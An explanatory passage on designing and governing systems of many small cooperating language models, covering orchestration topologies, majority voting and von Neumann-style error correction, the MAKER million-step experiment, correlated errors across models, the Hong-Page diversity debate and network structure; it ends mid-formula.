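# Governing AI systems made of many small cooperating models

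## What counts as a system of many small cooperating models

A system of many small cooperating models is software in which several language models complete one task by exchanging messages. Each model is cheap to run and handles a narrow part of the task. A language model is a neural network that takes text and continues it one fragment (a token) at a time. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program acts on its output. The model writes a command, such as a database query, and the program runs it and feeds the result back. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

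"Small" has no fixed boundary. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and serves one user's requests fast enough to be practical. In 2025 they were comfortable counting most models below ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as small. A survey from the same year, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), treats roughly one to twelve billion as the practical default for agents. Ten billion is a workable upper limit, provided it is used to identify models that an operator can afford to run in large numbers.

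A component is one model instance with a limited role, a limited context (the text it receives) and a set of permissions. Two components can run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and access. Some systems have an orchestrator, a component that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results.

### The formal description, and an invoice

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as

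$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

where $A$ is the set of agents, $E$ the environment they share, $C$ the communication topology (the graph of which agents can send messages to which others) and $\Omega$ the orchestration policy. The policy fixes how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override them, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when work stops. Each agent in turn consists of a reasoning policy (usually a language model), a set of permitted tool calls, a memory, and a decision function $\pi$ that maps the history so far to the next action.

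Suppose a firm receives supplier invoices by email. For each invoice, the system must read the amounts, compare them with the purchase order, check the bank account against the supplier register, and then pay the invoice or hold it. The environment $E$ consists of the mailbox, the order database, the register and the bank's payment interface.

The single-agent baseline does all of this in one loop:

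$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_t$ begins with the instruction and the invoice. The model issues an action $\alpha_t$, such as looking up the purchase order. The database returns the order as the observation $o_t$, and the program appends both to the history and calls the model again. If the history outgrows the model's context window, the program shortens it. Until then, everything the agent has read is available at every later step. A group of components lacks this advantage, because what one component has found must fit into a message before another can use it.

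In an *independent* arrangement, three components check the invoice without access to one another's work. One checks the arithmetic, one the purchase order, and one the bank account. Each sends its finding to an aggregator, which in Kim and colleagues' version only joins the findings together. If the order checker reports a match and the bank checker reports an unknown account, the output includes both findings, and nothing in the system resolves the contradiction.

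In a *centralized* arrangement, an orchestrator sends each checker its part of the invoice, reads the answers, and decides whether to pay. It can also return the invoice to the bank checker with a follow-up question. The checkers communicate only with the orchestrator. A *decentralized* arrangement has no orchestrator. The three checkers exchange findings over several rounds until they agree to pay or hold the invoice. A *hybrid* arrangement keeps the orchestrator but adds some direct links between checkers, so the order checker can send the arithmetic checker a request to reread a line without going through the orchestrator.

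The arrangements differ in how many times they call a model. The table estimates the number of calls for three checkers ($n = 3$) of at most four steps each ($k = 4$), two orchestrator rounds ($r = 2$), two debate rounds ($d = 2$) and one round of direct exchange ($p = 1$). The estimates treat Kim and colleagues' growth formulas as exact counts, which they are not.

| Arrangement | Message links | Model calls | Invoice example |
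|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | none | $k$ | 4 |
| Independent | each component to an aggregator | $nk + 1$ | 13 |
| Centralized | orchestrator with each component | $rnk + r$ | 26 |
| Decentralized | every component with every other | $dnk + 1$ | 25 |
| Hybrid | orchestrator with each component, plus some peer links | $rnk + r + p$ | 27 |

For a fair comparison, Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more steps than each agent in a group. Even so, they measured a coordination overhead, relative to the single agent, of 58% for independent systems and 515% for hybrid ones. Which arrangement performs best depends on the task. They tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with unpublished parameter counts. The definitions apply to models of any size, but the measurements may not hold for small ones.

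### Four things that look similar

Repeated sampling means running one model several times on the same prompt and keeping the most common answer. If one model reads the invoice total five times under the same instruction, the readings are five samples, not five cooperating models, because they don't differ in role, context or permissions. Kim and colleagues include an independent arrangement, which is close to repeated sampling, partly to isolate the effect of parallelism. ELM, a method for classifying pathology reports, is a borderline case. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pooling the votes of small models and having a large model verify the result. The vote alone would be an ensemble, but ELM as a whole belongs with the cooperating systems because the verifier has a different job and works on the other models'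 output.

A mixture-of-experts model is a single network in which some layers hold many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through a few of them. It counts as one component because the experts and the router are trained together, and an operator cannot give one expert its own instructions or withdraw its access to the bank. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, of which only about 4 billion are active for any one token. It needs roughly as much computation as a small model, but all 26 billion parameters have to sit in memory. Whether it counts as small therefore depends on whether the operator is short of compute or memory.

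One large agent that calls tools is still one agent. Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent if all perception, planning and action pass through one model's loop, however many tools the loop uses and however often the model reviews its own output. But as Belcak and colleagues point out, a tool can contain a language model, which makes the system harder to classify. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) presents such a system. A large model in the cloud writes a program that runs on the user's device and calls a small local model with a single question whenever it must interpret text. The small model is a component because it has a bounded role and context, but it is not an agent in Kim and colleagues' sense because it has no memory between calls and no actions to choose from. The design is therefore a system of cooperating models but not a team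 of agents.

A market of agents with rival owners differs in who sets $C$ and $\Omega$. In the invoice system, the firm decides which models communicate and can switch any part off. When the firm's agent negotiates a late fee with the supplier's agent, neither owner has that control over the other's agent, and each agent is part of the other's environment. If the firm rents a fraud checker from an outside vendor, it cannot inspect or retrain the model, but it controls what the checker receives and how its answer is used. That is enough to treat the checker as a component, though the firm can govern it only from outside.

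### Why build one

Belcak and colleagues, a group led from the chip maker NVIDIA, made the best-known case for using small models in agents. They argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a general model can do, because it reads one kind of request, fills in one kind of form and returns one format. A small model fine-tuned on that narrow job should do it well enough, and latency, energy use and computation are 10 to 30 times lower when serving a seven-billion-parameter model than when serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours and, as a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 training examples, which an operator can collect from the logs of a running agent. The operator can therefore start with a large model, sort its calls into recurring types and replace it with small models one type at a time, while keeping large models for open conversation and hard reasoning.

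Their paper addresses two serious objections. The first is that scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's size to its performance, suggest that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better. The authors reply that fine-tuning and extra computation at the moment of use can close the gap on a narrow task, and that a well-divided task requires little broad understanding. The second objection is economic. A shared large model stays busy, while a specialized small one may sit idle between requests. The authors concede that this question is open. They also estimate that small models could take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, three open-source agents. They based these estimates on their judgment of what each agent uses its model for, and did not try replacing any of the models.

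Tests from 2026 narrow the claim. Kasnesis and colleagues tested nine models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to a frontier commercial model, in a deployed home-automation system with five kinds of model call, using 280 cases. The best all-round local model was statistically indistinguishable from both commercial models on every kind of call except writing code. In live use, the system succeeded 39 times out of 43 when it used a commercial model only for planning and writing code. Using the commercial model for every call gave the same result, so the mixed setup matched it at 28% of the cost. Running every call locally gave 35 successes.

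That result favours mixing model sizes more than it favours small models themselves, because the local model was the 26-billion-parameter Gemma. Local models with fewer than ten billion parameters keep up with the frontier model only on the two labelling tasks. The best of them scores 52% on planning, against 84% for the frontier model, and 82% on turning requests into device commands, against 99%. Some also fail in a way that average accuracy doesn't show. One Gemma model in the two-billion-parameter class acted on 87% of requests for devices that the building did not have, usually by operating some other device.

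Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, apply a different test. At PayPal, they gave untuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters four routine tasks from inside an agent: approving shell commands, recalling relevant memories, deciding what to store and selecting tools. To pass, a model had to reach, with statistical confidence, a threshold derived from a lightweight method that uses no language model, such as keyword search. None of the 16 combinations of model and task passed, and neither did any of 12 with Llama models. On shell commands, the 8-billion-parameter model had a false-approval rate of 46%, against a limit of 17%. These results count against using small models in an agent without fine-tuning, but they do not refute Belcak and colleagues, whose argument rests on fine-tuning, which Hu and Ramachandran deliberately left out. Small models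 did help in one use, where a 4-billion-parameter model ranked 20 candidates preselected by keyword search better than the search had.

Privacy is the reason with the clearest support. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across phone apps, Radovič and colleagues found that no model under five billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of tasks on its own. Small models were more useful for answering single questions inside a program written by a larger model in the cloud. With a 27-billion-parameter planner, success on the ordinary test set rose from 45.8% for the program alone to 61.3% with a 2-billion-parameter helper, and the user's data stayed on the device except for anything an error report might include. The same planner reached 81.0% when it read everything in the cloud, so keeping the data on the device lowered success by about 20 points.

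Deployed systems often don't need to respond quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, reports that 66% of the deployed systems surveyed could tolerate response times of minutes or longer, and only 5 of 20 case studies needed answers in real time.

In the invoice system, narrow permissions deny bank access to the component that reads emails from strangers, so a malicious attachment cannot make it pay anyone directly. Deployed systems already use read-only modes and access rights that mirror those of the user. Narrow permissions don't require small models, which only make it affordable to split a job into many restricted parts.

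Deployments lag well behind the argument for small models. Pan and colleagues, using data from April to November 2025, found that 17 of 20 case studies used closed commercial models, mostly frontier ones, because their cost was negligible next to the wages of the experts whose work the agents supported. Of the 22 survey respondents who answered the question, 59% combined several models, though often for reasons unrelated to size. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter up to November 2025, found that models under 15 billion parameters were losing share to larger open ones, though it warns that its data exclude self-hosted models, which are disproportionately small. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that small tool-using models are in production in a data-analytics system, but that they are weak at long contexts and open-ended tasks. On this evidence, small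 models have an established role in labelling, extracting information and answering bounded questions, but the claim that they will do most agent work is still a forecast.

### Three questions under one word

Governance of such a system means the rules, checks and assignments of authority that constrain it. The word covers three questions that are easy to confuse.

One question is how the parts are coordinated. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. In the invoice system, coordination determines whether the bank check comes before or after the order check, and which finding prevails when they conflict. The topology and the orchestration policy fully specify both.

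Another question is how anyone checks the system while it runs. A clerk might have to approve payments above some limit, a log might record every message, and a separate program might block transfers to new accounts. Without such checks, even a well-coordinated system can pay a forged invoice.

The remaining question is whether the firm that ran the system, the developer who assembled it, or the company that supplied a model is responsible for the lost money. Knowing the system's components does not settle this, and a clerk's approval of each payment settles it only in part. Practitioners have so far been more concerned with other problems. When Pan and colleagues asked them for their top development priority, 38% named core technical performance (which includes reliability), 17% named compliance, and 3% named governance.

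## Voting, redundancy and the problem of shared errors

In the invoice system, each check depends on a single component, so one misreading can send money to the wrong account. The operator can have several components repeat the same check and follow the majority, which is affordable when the models are small. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the components make mistakes on the same invoices.

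### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic case in 1785. An odd number $n$ of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

If voters err independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.8% with eleven. Whenever each voter is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the result worse, and eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 25% of the time. Independence matters as much as individual accuracy, because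 voters who always copy one another are no more accurate as a group than one voter alone. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any wrong answer.

Condorcet took for granted that someone counts the votes correctly. John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He asked how to build a dependable computing machine when every part fails with some probability $\varepsilon$, including the parts that correct errors. His basic device is a majority organ, which takes three inputs and outputs the value that at least two of them share. If each input is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

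$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and inputs are wrong 5% of the time, one organ reduces the error to 1.7%. After a few more stages, the error settles near 1.03%, however long the computation runs. It can't fall below $\varepsilon$, because nothing corrects the last organ's own errors. The scheme works only if $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth. Above that, each stage brings the error rate closer to 50%.

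Giving every organ three independent inputs means building three copies of everything before it, so the number of parts triples with each stage. Von Neumann's more practical design carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and shuffles the lines at random between stages, which keeps the inputs to any one organ close to independent.

When language models vote, ordinary code counts the votes, so the counter hardly ever fails. The part of von Neumann's work that applies here is correcting errors at every stage instead of once at the end. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a similar analysis for agents, using a method from error-correcting codes that tracks the error rate from stage to stage. Its model excludes debate between agents because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

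### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied stage-by-stage correction to a very long chain of model calls. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle has three pegs, and the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes to the last peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

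MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which is one call to gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model of unpublished size. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the strategy is to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The agent replies with a move and the resulting position, which are the only parts of the history the next agent receives.

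A program discards every reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks for a new one. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They discard malformed replies instead of repairing them because, in their preliminary experiments, replies with format errors often had reasoning errors too. The remaining replies count as votes. The program requests at least three in parallel and keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, with $k = 3$ in the full run. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, is 0 for the first vote and 0.1 for the rest.

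To see why a lead of $k$ works, suppose that each vote is correct with probability $p$ and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. In any race that the correct answer wins, it has received exactly $k$ more votes than the rival. Swapping every vote turns this into a race that the rival wins, and multiplies its probability by $((1-p)/p)^k$. The odds in favour of the correct answer are therefore $(p/(1-p))^k$, and the probability of completing all $s$ steps correctly is

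$$P_{\text{full}} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If a system must complete a million steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect run without voting is about $10^{-4365}$. With $k = 3$, each step fails with probability $(1/99)^3$, or about one in a million, so a million steps produce about one failure on average and the chance of a perfect run is 0.36. With $k = 4$, the failure rate falls by another factor of 99 and the chance of a perfect run rises to 0.99.

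The lead needed to complete the task with probability $t$ is

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\left((1-p)/p\right)} \right\rceil$$

which grows only with the logarithm of $s$. At 99% accuracy and a target of $t = 0.9$, a thousand steps need $k = 2$, a million need $k = 4$ and a billion need $k = 5$. The model's accuracy matters far more than the length of the task. The expected number of votes per step is roughly $k/(2p-1)$, which gives these values for a million steps and the same target:

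| Accuracy per step | Lead $k$ needed | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |
| 51% | 402 | about 20,000 |

The table shows that a model that is right 90% of the time can match one that is right 99% of the time by making two and a half times as many calls. A model that is right 60% of the time needs fifty times as many, which more than cancels the 10- to 30-fold saving that Belcak and colleagues claim for small models.

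Meyerson and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose their model. They compared candidates ranging from a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters to Kimi K2 with a trillion. Among the commercial models, gpt-4.1-nano was cheapest per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini because it had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task. They rejected the cheapest option overall, an open model with 20 billion parameters called gpt-oss-20B, because its hosting service was less reliable. MAKER therefore shows what cheap models can do, but its main result does not come from a model known to have fewer than ten billion parameters.

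The cost also depends on how many steps each agent takes. Suppose an agent makes $m$ moves in one reply. Two replies then count as the same vote only if all $m$ moves match, and a fully correct reply appears with probability $p^m$. If $c$ is the cost of generating one step, the whole task costs about

$$C \approx \frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

so the cost grows exponentially with $m$. At 99% accuracy the factor $1/p^{m-1}$ is 1.09 for ten moves per agent, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. Longer assignments also mean fewer separate votes to win, which lowers the required $k$ a little. In this example the formula even makes ten moves per agent slightly cheaper than one. It assumes, however, that accuracy stays the same as the reply gets longer, and Meyerson and colleagues expect it to fall.

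The full run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and one step needed 18. After the first three votes, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts.

### What the result depends on

Each call to a MAKER agent applied a two-part rule to a list of numbers, and the steps were fixed before the run began, so the agents did no planning. Anyone who can specify a task this completely can often write an ordinary program for it, and Meyerson and colleagues concede that this is true of Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out instructions over many steps, separately from whether they can work out what to do. In the invoice system, comparing each line with the purchase order divides into steps this small, but deciding whether a supplier's reason for changing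 its bank account is believable does not.

In another version, the agents find the steps themselves. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and others vote on the proposals. The process repeats on each part until the pieces are simple enough to solve directly. With gpt-4.1-mini throughout and a fixed limit on the number of splits, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above a single agent's results. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because school arithmetic books explain how to break up a multiplication, and the model may have been reproducing a known method. The system still needs to be tested on a problem whose steps nobody has written down.

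The formulas also assume that errors fall evenly across the steps. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues put 10,000 randomly chosen steps through gpt-4.1-mini twice and found no step that was wrong both times. But a sample of that size would probably contain no double errors even if the full run included a few dozen steps that the model tends to get wrong. Chance alone was also unlikely to produce one, because at an error rate near one in a thousand it does so about once in a million steps.

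If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps of the full run. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens, particularly when a program repaired malformed replies instead of rejecting them. Discarding long and malformed replies removed some of these double errors but did little to lower the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but there were too few of them to affect the average much.

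An average error rate can hide the problem. Suppose that on 50 of the million steps, each vote is a coin toss between right and wrong. These steps raise the average error rate by only 0.0025 percentage points, but the first two votes will both be wrong on about twelve of them.

Red-flagging also relied on some knowledge of the puzzle. The format checker rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. This rule checks content, and many tasks have no equivalent. An invoice checker can confirm that the lines add up to the total, but it has no comparable rule for confirming that it read the supplier's name correctly.

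The step that took 18 votes is an example of a shared error. One peg held a stack of disks with disk 2 on top, but in several replies the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be the top one, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these replies put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so the program counted the same mistake as two different answers and split its votes. The correct answer eventually won.

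More voting reliably leads to the correct answer only if that answer is the most likely one at every step. If a wrong answer is more likely at some step, more voting makes the correct answer less likely to win. For example, if a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of 3 votes selects the correct answer with probability 0.23, and requiring a lead of 10 reduces that to 0.02.

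Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where voting fails because the model repeats the same errors. In Checkers Jumping, a row of $n$ red checkers and a row of $n$ blue ones must change places, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, gave each move to a separate call and used MAKER's voting rule with a lead of 3, but without red-flagging. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of runs at $n = 11$ but only 16% at $n = 12$, which takes 168 moves, compared with a million in MAKER's task. The model was almost always right on most of these moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting repeatedly settled on the same wrong answer.

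The errors arose because, when a move extended a long run of red checkers, o4-mini tended to lose one as it copied out the board. The resulting board was too short, so a content check like the one in MAKER's program could have rejected it. Pushkin and Abbé leave open how far red-flagging would help with such errors.

One remedy gives each call slightly more to do. The system first takes several votes on the next move alone and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then takes a vote among the remaining sequences on the current move. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% at $n = 12$ and reached 76% at $n = 13$, using four to five times as many tokens as plain voting. Varying the starting position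 helps because a step can be hard from one position and easy from another. GPT-5.2 got one hard step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier.

Even unanimous votes became unreliable on the largest boards, where the initial votes agreed on wrong answers so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes to 70 per step. All four models in the study are much more capable than the small models considered here, and a weaker model is likely to have more steps on which it is usually wrong.

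### The effective number of voters

Errors are correlated when several components fail on the same input more often than they would by chance. This can happen even if the components never exchange messages. Two calls to the same model are separate random draws, but both are likely to fail on a hard invoice and succeed on an easy one, so their errors are correlated across many invoices.

Let $r$ be the average correlation between any two voters' records of being right or wrong, where 0 means that the records are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, the share of correct votes among $n$ voters of accuracy $p$ has variance

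$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

Independent voters would give $p(1-p)/n$. Asking how many independent voters would produce the same variance gives the effective number of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.3$, ten voters are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred to about 3.3. Adding more voters can never raise this number above $1/r$, or 3.33. At a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 10. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same limit to panels of models that judge other models' answers, where a long list of agreeing judges can look like far more evidence than it is.

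The effective number describes how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is right. Suppose a checker reads 80% of invoices correctly in each of two mixes. In the first mix, every reading is right on half the invoices, and each reading is right 60% of the time on the other half. In the second, each reading is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the invoices and 40% of the time on the rest. Both mixes have a correlation of 0.25, so the effective number of voters can never exceed 4 in either. But the majority of a very large group of voters gets every invoice right in the first mix and a fifth of them wrong in the second, the same share as a single checker.

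*Odds Law* (2026) states the general rule behind this example. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If correlation between voters only adds noise, voting needs more voters to reach the same accuracy, but if it makes the whole group more likely to be wrong than right on certain inputs, adding voters will not correct the majority on those inputs.

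A small group can even do worse than its members. Suppose three checkers review 100 invoices, 30 of them difficult, and exactly two checkers are wrong on each difficult one. If the mistakes are evenly spread, each checker is wrong on 20 invoices, but the majority is wrong on all 30. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states that a majority's error rate never exceeds twice the average error rate of its members.

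For intermediate cases, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models a shared hidden factor that influences every voter. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time and the hidden factor gives them a correlation of 0.3, the vote still gets about 6% of cases wrong, however many voters there are. At a correlation of 0.77 it gets about 17% wrong, which is little better than one voter. These correlations are between the voters' hidden tendencies in the model, and the correlation between the resulting errors is lower.

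### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though different developers train their models separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 open models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

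These percentages measure whether wrong votes concentrate on one rival answer, which is the worst case in MAKER's analysis. They are not values of $r$, so they can't be used in the formula for the effective number of voters.

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. This gives weaker models a slight advantage in a vote because their errors are more scattered, although they make more of them.

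Reliance on the same model or similar ones for many decisions is often called model monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated its effect in hiring. Up to 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Part of that gap is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere, but it also shows how little a variety of models can help someone they all underrate.

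Later measurements, mostly on other tasks, showed even stronger overlap in errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one.

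The forecasting study used some of the best-known commercial models, so it offers little evidence about small ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested systems much closer to those discussed here, with teams of up to 30 agents built from models with seven or eight billion parameters. They estimated each team's effective size from how varied its agents' answers were. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B had an effective size of about 1.2 agents. On word problems with numerical answers, the effective size was about six when each copy reconsidered its own answer, but only 1.8 when the copies debated and saw one another's answers.

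A weakness of this measure is that it counts agreement on a correct answer as redundancy, even though such agreement isn't a problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the analysis using whether each answer was right or wrong, and again found a firm limit to the team's effective size.

Debating did not improve accuracy significantly more than having each copy reconsider its own answer. On the word problems, a single model was right about 10% of the time. Reconsidering added 18 percentage points to the team's score, and debating added 16. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a second attempt, and very little from seeing the other copies' answers, at least when all the copies run on the same model.

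Bertalanič and Fortuna found that combining equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the limit on the effective size of debating teams from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. The larger Qwen2.5-32B showed more redundancy than the 7B version on every task, which fits Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding about accurate models. For an operator of small models, adding a second or third model family helps more than adding another 20 copies of the first, although three families are still not equivalent to three independent voters.

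Components can also differ in what they read. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that decide whether a speaker at a city council meeting is a member of the public. All three use the same model but present the recording to it in different ways. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were shared with neither of the others, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any classifier alone. In the invoice system, one checker could read the scanned page while another reads the text of the email. Meyerson and colleagues suggest a simpler variant, rewording the prompt for each vote.

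Rewording the question or adding a different model probably works better against some kinds of mistake than others. On the Colombian law questions, the models tended to give the same plausible wrong answer, and these measures will often not prevent that. In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that different models made copying errors at largely different steps, so a mixed group might have outvoted the errors that defeated each model alone, though they did not test this. Much of the work proposed for small models, such as copying figures and filling in forms, seems more likely to produce copying errors of this kind, but that is a guess until someone measures how correlated small models' errors are on those jobs.

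### Can diversity beat ability?

An operator who accepts the case for variety still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. The best-known argument for giving up a lot is a theorem Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, each problem solver starts from a solution and improves it until stuck. When one member of a group gets stuck, another continues from that solution, and the group stops when nobody can improve it further. Hong and Page assume that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that no solver always finds the best one. They also assume that for every solution short of the best, some type of solver can improve it, and that one type is better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a randomly chosen group of suitable size does better than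 a group of the same size made up of the pool's best individual solvers.

The proof relies on duplicates. There are finitely many types of solver, so a sufficiently large pool contains many copies of the best type, and a group of top performers consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck in the same places. A sufficiently large random group almost certainly includes every type, so whenever one solver gets stuck, another can continue.

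The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the result in 2014. She argued that the theorem is close to trivial once one notices the duplicates, and that it has no bearing on real groups, whose most capable members are not clones. Hong and Page had supported the theorem with computer simulations, but Thompson attributed the success of their diverse groups to random selection rather than diversity.

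Page published a reply defending the result. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer also defended diversity, arguing that Thompson was wrong to credit randomness and that the debate needed a better measure of diversity. That year Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the simulation and found that the outcome depends on the problem. The original simulation used a highly random landscape of solutions, where experience with one part reveals nothing about another. On smoother landscapes, where skill carries over, groups of the best performers can beat diverse groups.

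*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with Thompson and rejects Page's reply. It treats the clones and their random selection as extra assumptions unrelated to diversity or ability. It gives counterexamples that arise when some of the original assumptions are removed, and proves the opposing theorem that ability trumps diversity, under conditions it considers fairer. Much of its criticism concerns the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the Hong-Page theorem to argue for democracy.

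The objection about clones is strong for people but much weaker for language models. An operator who starts a hundred copies of the most accurate small model has created the group of clones that Hong and Page describe. The copies differ only through random sampling, so if the model is usually wrong on some input, the group will usually be wrong too.

Hong and Page's model also assumes that everyone can tell when one solution is better than another, and this assumption causes more trouble in practice. Voting does not identify the better answer, which is why 15 models voting on questions of Colombian law scored below the best single model, even though at least one of them was correct on 98.4% of the questions. Diversity is most useful when answers can be checked from outside the group, for example by a program that runs code against its tests or adds up the lines of an invoice. Without such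 a check, an operator should add a weaker model only if its errors are different enough to offset its lower accuracy, and should measure this on the actual task before relying on it.

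## What the pattern of connections determines

After an operator chooses the components, someone must still decide which of them exchange messages. Whatever models the operator uses, that decision limits what information can reach each component, how quickly and efficiently it gets there, and which other components it passes through.

### Distance, degree and bottlenecks

The path length between two components is the number of links on the shortest route from one to the other. The longest path length in a network is its diameter, written $D$. A component's degree is the number of components it exchanges messages with directly, and a hub is a component with a much higher degree than most others. A bottleneck is a component or link that every route between two parts of the network crosses.

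Suppose the components work in rounds, and in each round every component sends a message to each neighbour and reads what the neighbours sent. Let $K_r(v)$ be the set of components whose starting information can have reached component $v$ after $r$ rounds, and let $N(v)$ be its neighbours. Then

$$K_0(v) = \{v\}, \qquad K_{r+1}(v) = K_r(v) \cup \bigcup_{u \in N(v)} K_r(u)$$

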